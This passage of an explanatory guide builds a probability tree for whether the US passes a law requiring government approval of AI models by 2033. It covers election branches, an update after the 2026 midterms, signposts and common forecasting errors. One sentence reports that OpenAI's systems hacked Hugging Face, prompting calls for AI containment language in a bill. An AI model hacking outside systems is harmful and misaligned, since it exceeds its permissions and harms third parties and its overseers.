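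Deleting every path below a minimum probability is most misleading when a rare path would have a very large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one path has a 2% chance and would do 50 times as much harm as each of the others. It contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit of expected harm, while all the other paths together contribute 0.98. Deleting it would leave out just over half of the expected harm.

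The British government uses a minimum probability of this kind. As Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, its national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. They argue that this excludes new and uncertain risks like those from advanced AI, although some forecasts put such risks well above the minimum.

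Planning for the most likely version of a risk can fail too. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that spreads before symptoms appear, as Covid does.

Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They take three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and collect a scenario for each of the eight combinations. If several fit, they use the most severe one. They then ask what capabilities a government would need in each scenario. In their small pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative.

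This method suits someone who has to prepare for a crisis, but it can't give the probability that a law will pass. A writer who needs both can apply the minimum to ordinary paths and exempt any path with an extreme effect. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a conflict over Taiwan deserves a full defence plan even if planners think it unlikely.

### A complete tree to January 2033

For an American approval law, most of the ten elections and congresses drop out.

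| Date | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France 2027 and 2032, Germany 2029, European Parliament 2029 | Drop | Little influence on a law in Congress |
| China's party congress, 2027 | Milestone | Xi will probably stay, and any effect on Congress is indirect |
| Taiwan, January 2028 | Milestone | The held-back share covers any crisis that follows |
| United States, November 2028 | Split | The result is open and the candidates may differ widely |
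| United States, November 2030 | Split on one branch | Matters mainly under a president who wants the law |
| China's party congress and US elections, autumn 2032 | Drop | Too late for the end date |

The Congress that begins in January 2027 could also pass the law before anyone votes in 2028. That decision has no fixed date, so the split goes at the end of that Congress, in January 2029. All probabilities from this split onward are illustrative.

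The chance that this Congress enacts an approval law is 15%. If it doesn't, the 2028 winner is one of three kinds of president:

- A champion, who fights for the law (30%). Congress passes it by January 2031 with probability 50%.
- An accepter, who would sign it but doesn't lead (50%). The chance is 22%.
- An opponent (20%). The chance is 5%.

These are the earlier figures for a licensing law, rounded. The tree merges the Democrat who didn't fight for that law (20%) with the Republican who did (25%) because the odds are nearly the same, even though the story would be different under each.

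The 2030 midterms change the law's chances only if a champion is president and the law has not yet passed. In that case, the law has a 40% chance of passing in the following two years if the president's party keeps both chambers (25% likely) and a 10% chance if it loses one or both (75% likely). The overall chance is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%. The chance over the same two years is 10% under an accepter and 3% under an opponent.

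The last step before adding up the branches is to reserve some probability for unscheduled transitions and incidents. The tree reserves 20%, with a 50% chance of the law if such an event happens. Of the 20 turns in AI policy since 2023, seven followed an incident, a new model or an unscheduled change of leader, which would justify reserving about a third. The tree uses a lower figure because most of those turns were executive acts, and it takes a more serious incident to get a law through Congress.

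The other 80% divides like this:

- This Congress passes the law: 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%
- It doesn't: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%
- A champion then wins: 0.68 × 0.30 = 20.4%
- An accepter then wins: 0.68 × 0.50 = 34%
- An opponent then wins: 0.68 × 0.20 = 13.6%

Half of the champion's 20.4% probability ends with a law by January 2031. The other half would split at the midterms into paths of 2.6% and 7.7%. The 2.6% path is below the 3% minimum, so the tree merges the two paths and uses the 17.5% average.

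| Path | Probability | Chance of the law | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unscheduled event sets the policy | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| The 2027–2028 Congress passes the law | 12% | 100% | 12.0 |
| A champion wins and gets the law by January 2031 | 10.2% | 100% | 10.2 |
| A champion wins but has no law by January 2031 | 10.2% | 17.5% | 1.8 |
| An accepter wins | 34% | 30% | 10.2 |
| An opponent wins | 13.6% | 8% | 1.1 |
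| Total | 100% | | 45% |

The six paths to an approval law by January 2033 add up to a chance of about 45%. That total would be 40% if the 2027–2028 Congress had a 5% chance of passing the law, and 53% if it had a 30% chance. Doubling the probability held back for unscheduled events, from 20% to 40%, would raise the total by only one point, because the law is about as likely after such an event (50%) as on the rest of the tree (44%). Raising the law's chance after such an event to 80% would bring the total to 51%.

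The tree also leaves out some links between its parts. If Trump vetoed an approval law in 2027, for example, the veto could become a campaign issue and make a champion more likely to win in 2028.

The timing of the law matters as much as the total. Only 12 of the 45 points definitely come before January 2029, though some of the 10 points from unscheduled events may also come before then. The other 23 points are for laws signed by a later president, after which an agency would need a year or more to write the rules. The illustrative two-year forecast of AI progress gave a 53% chance that the decisive period would arrive before January 2029. Someone who believes that forecast has little reason to be reassured by the later laws.

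### Updating after the 2026 midterms

The 15% estimate for the 2027–2028 Congress would have been lower before the November 2026 midterms. The main federal proposals at that time would have required much less than approval. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

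In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The bill would also have stopped states from adding their own obligations in those areas.

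After OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House Democrats were also preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won the midterms, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The most likely federal law would therefore require audits and reporting in return for limits on the states.

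To update a tree when a date passes, the writer gives the outcome that happened a probability of 100%, deletes the others and recalculates. The table below shows how the branches might have stood on the eve of the midterms. The outcome probabilities follow Polymarket's prices, except the 8% for a majority of 56 or more senators, which comes from The Economist's model. The law's chances are illustrative and assume no major unscheduled event.

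| Midterm outcome | Probability before the vote | Chance of an approval law by January 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats win both chambers, with at least 56 senators | 8% | 20% |
| Democrats win both chambers, with fewer senators | 63% | 8% |
| Democrats win only the House | 23% | 4% |
| Republicans win both chambers | 6% | 2% |

The overall chance before the vote was 0.08 × 20% + 0.63 × 8% + 0.23 × 4% + 0.06 × 2%, or about 8%. Democrats won 56 seats, so the mechanical update raises it to 20%.

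A writer with a single branch for "Democrats win both chambers" would have given the law a 9% chance on that branch and barely changed the forecast on election night. Traders already thought a Democratic victory in both chambers was 71% likely, so that news alone could have multiplied the chance of any policy by at most 1.41 (1 ÷ 0.71). Anyone who thinks the midterms made a strong law far more likely has to argue that the size of the win mattered or that the result changed something else.

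In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer on 4 November, Hashim (2026) wrote that strong AI legislation now looked "much more likely". With 56 senators, Democrats need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and he thinks the scale of the defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump. Leading the Future, the industry's main political committee, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, so members of Congress have less reason to fear it.

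Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Hashim thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers he blames, and because AI companies will tone down their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. He adds that with Trump "nothing is certain".

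National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* gives reasons to doubt that Democratic gains in Congress would lead to comprehensive AI legislation without a major AI incident. Democrats would face a veto and the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and attention will soon turn to the 2028 campaign. They also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and tax, and their proposals range from technical standards to a federal charter like a bank's. According to the article, oversight will probably come first, and legislation on chip export controls and children's online safety is more likely to pass. Cato Institute also expects federal debate to stall, with more of the policymaking happening in the states.

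The veto is the strongest of these objections. Four Republican senators is not many to win over for a popular cause, but Trump has repeatedly opposed strict regulation, and his June order on testing new models ruled out compulsory licensing. Hashim's answer depends on Trump changing his mind, and a month later there was no sign that he had.

Events in Congress since the vote support both sides. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, the bill closest to the approval law in the tree. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer would have to let the National Security Agency examine a powerful model for 30 days before releasing it, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but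 could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That exception would probably keep a slow agency from holding up a model for years, but it would also let a risky model through if the agency didn't have enough staff.

Trahan has rewritten the FRONTIER Act. Her outline, released on 19 November, makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. A stricter bill with less Republican support could pass the House easily but fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

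More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee because it would take over some of their work. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers hadn't agreed on which core ideas to include in a final bill or whether it should override state laws. In the same article, Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because states have begun passing their own laws.

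In December, 15% seems a better illustrative estimate than the 20% of election night, though it is still almost twice the estimate before the vote. A writer should record why the estimate fell, so that later readers can separate the effect of the election result from the judgement that followed it.

### Signposts for the worked tree

Hashim's forecast is useful because it can be proved wrong within months. If neither chamber has voted on a strong frontier bill by summer 2027, his timetable will have been wrong. The estimates in this table are again illustrative.

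| Signpost | Deadline | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A committee approves a bill that requires government approval, with votes from both parties | 30 June 2027 | The 15% for this Congress rises to 30%; otherwise it falls to 7.5% |
| Trump vetoes an approval law and Congress doesn't override him | January 2029 | This Congress's chance falls close to zero |
| A party's nominee promises an approval law | Summer 2028 | The chance that a champion wins rises above 30% |
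| The president's party keeps both chambers | 5 November 2030 | Under a champion without a law, the chance rises from 17.5% to 40% |
| The government forces another model off the market, or an AI system disrupts essential services | Any time | The writer moves to the unscheduled-event path and builds it out |

The estimate before a signpost must equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by their probabilities. If a committee vote has a one-in-three chance of happening, and the estimate would rise to 30% with a vote and fall to 7.5% without one, the current estimate should be ⅓ × 30% + ⅔ × 7.5% = 15%. A writer who plans to move from 15% to 30% after a vote but stay at 15% without one has set the current estimate too low.

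Signposts should cover AI progress as well as politics. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would force a planner to reconsider long timelines: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that does more than half of AI research work. If either happened early in 2027, the scenario writer would need to reconsider whether the 2028 election comes early enough to justify a branch.

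### Common errors and how to check for them

A writer can mistake an election or a change of leadership for the cause of events that happen around the same time. The outgoing Congress, under Republican leaders, has been preparing tighter limits on chip sales to China, but a future timeline could wrongly attribute them to Democrats winning Congress in November 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip export bills to the yearly defence bill, which hadn't yet passed. Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed the year before.

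Much of the difference is probably due to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China, which newspapers broke before the election. Whether the election was a branch point can be tested by retelling the episode with the other side winning on the same day and everything else unchanged. If the policy still happens, the election date is a milestone rather than a branch point. Here the policy probably would have happened anyway, although Hashim may be right that losing made Republicans more willing to defy Trump.

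Writers may also give the party they prefer a better future, usually through slightly better luck at each step rather than one implausible event. Suppose a good outcome depends on five steps, and a writer gives each a 60% chance under one party and 50% under the other for no stated reason. The good outcome is then about 2.5 times as likely under the first party (7.8%) as under the second (3.1%).

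Writers who choose scenarios without a rule can skew them unintentionally. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the agency drew from them. A writer can guard against this by first listing the combinations of election winner and policy outcome to cover. If either of two parties can win and the policy can succeed or fail, the writer needs four stories, including one in which the preferred party wins and the policy fails. The writer can also swap the party names and give the draft to supporters of both parties. If the swapped story seems absurd to them, the writer should be able to point to a vote, a bill or a platform that explains the difference.

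Leaving a past branch open is an easier error to find. A timeline that still says "if Republicans keep the Senate" in December 2026 is out of date. But the error can also change the numbers without being visible in the text. If the worked tree had kept the pre-election 8% for the 2027–2028 Congress, its total would be about 42% instead of 45%. Every split should therefore include the date on which it closes, and the writer should then resolve it and recalculate everything downstream. Branches that depend on a bill's text also need updating. A branch in which Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July now describes a version that its Democratic co-author has abandoned.

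The hardest error to see is omitting actions that people take because they expect a particular result. For example, on 1 December the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to Trump, who has signalled that he will sign it. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) says the bill speeds up approvals for data centres and other projects on federal land. An activist group quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) says that the AI and oil industries were doing everything they could to pass it before the new majority arrived.

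The group opposed the bill, so its account of the motive needs some caution. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to September, before the election, and two Democratic senators helped write it. But the incoming House has many more members who campaigned against data centres, which gave the bill's supporters an obvious reason to hurry.

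Companies are preparing in other ways too. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects Congress to examine how AI companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and sets out steps companies can take now. Some companies may change how they test models before Congress holds its first hearing.

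A writer can look for actions taken in anticipation of a handover by listing everyone who can read the polls and asking what each would gain by acting before it. Those actions belong in the part of the timeline that the branches share. If policy in a draft is the same on the eve of the election as it was a year earlier, the writer has probably missed some of them.

Anticipation can also make an election look less important than it was. Suppose that in the summer of 2028, AI companies agree to government testing because they expect a strict president to win. Testing then continues on both branches in 2029, so the policy gap between them is zero. The writer might conclude that the election did not affect testing, although the companies agreed to it only because the election was coming.
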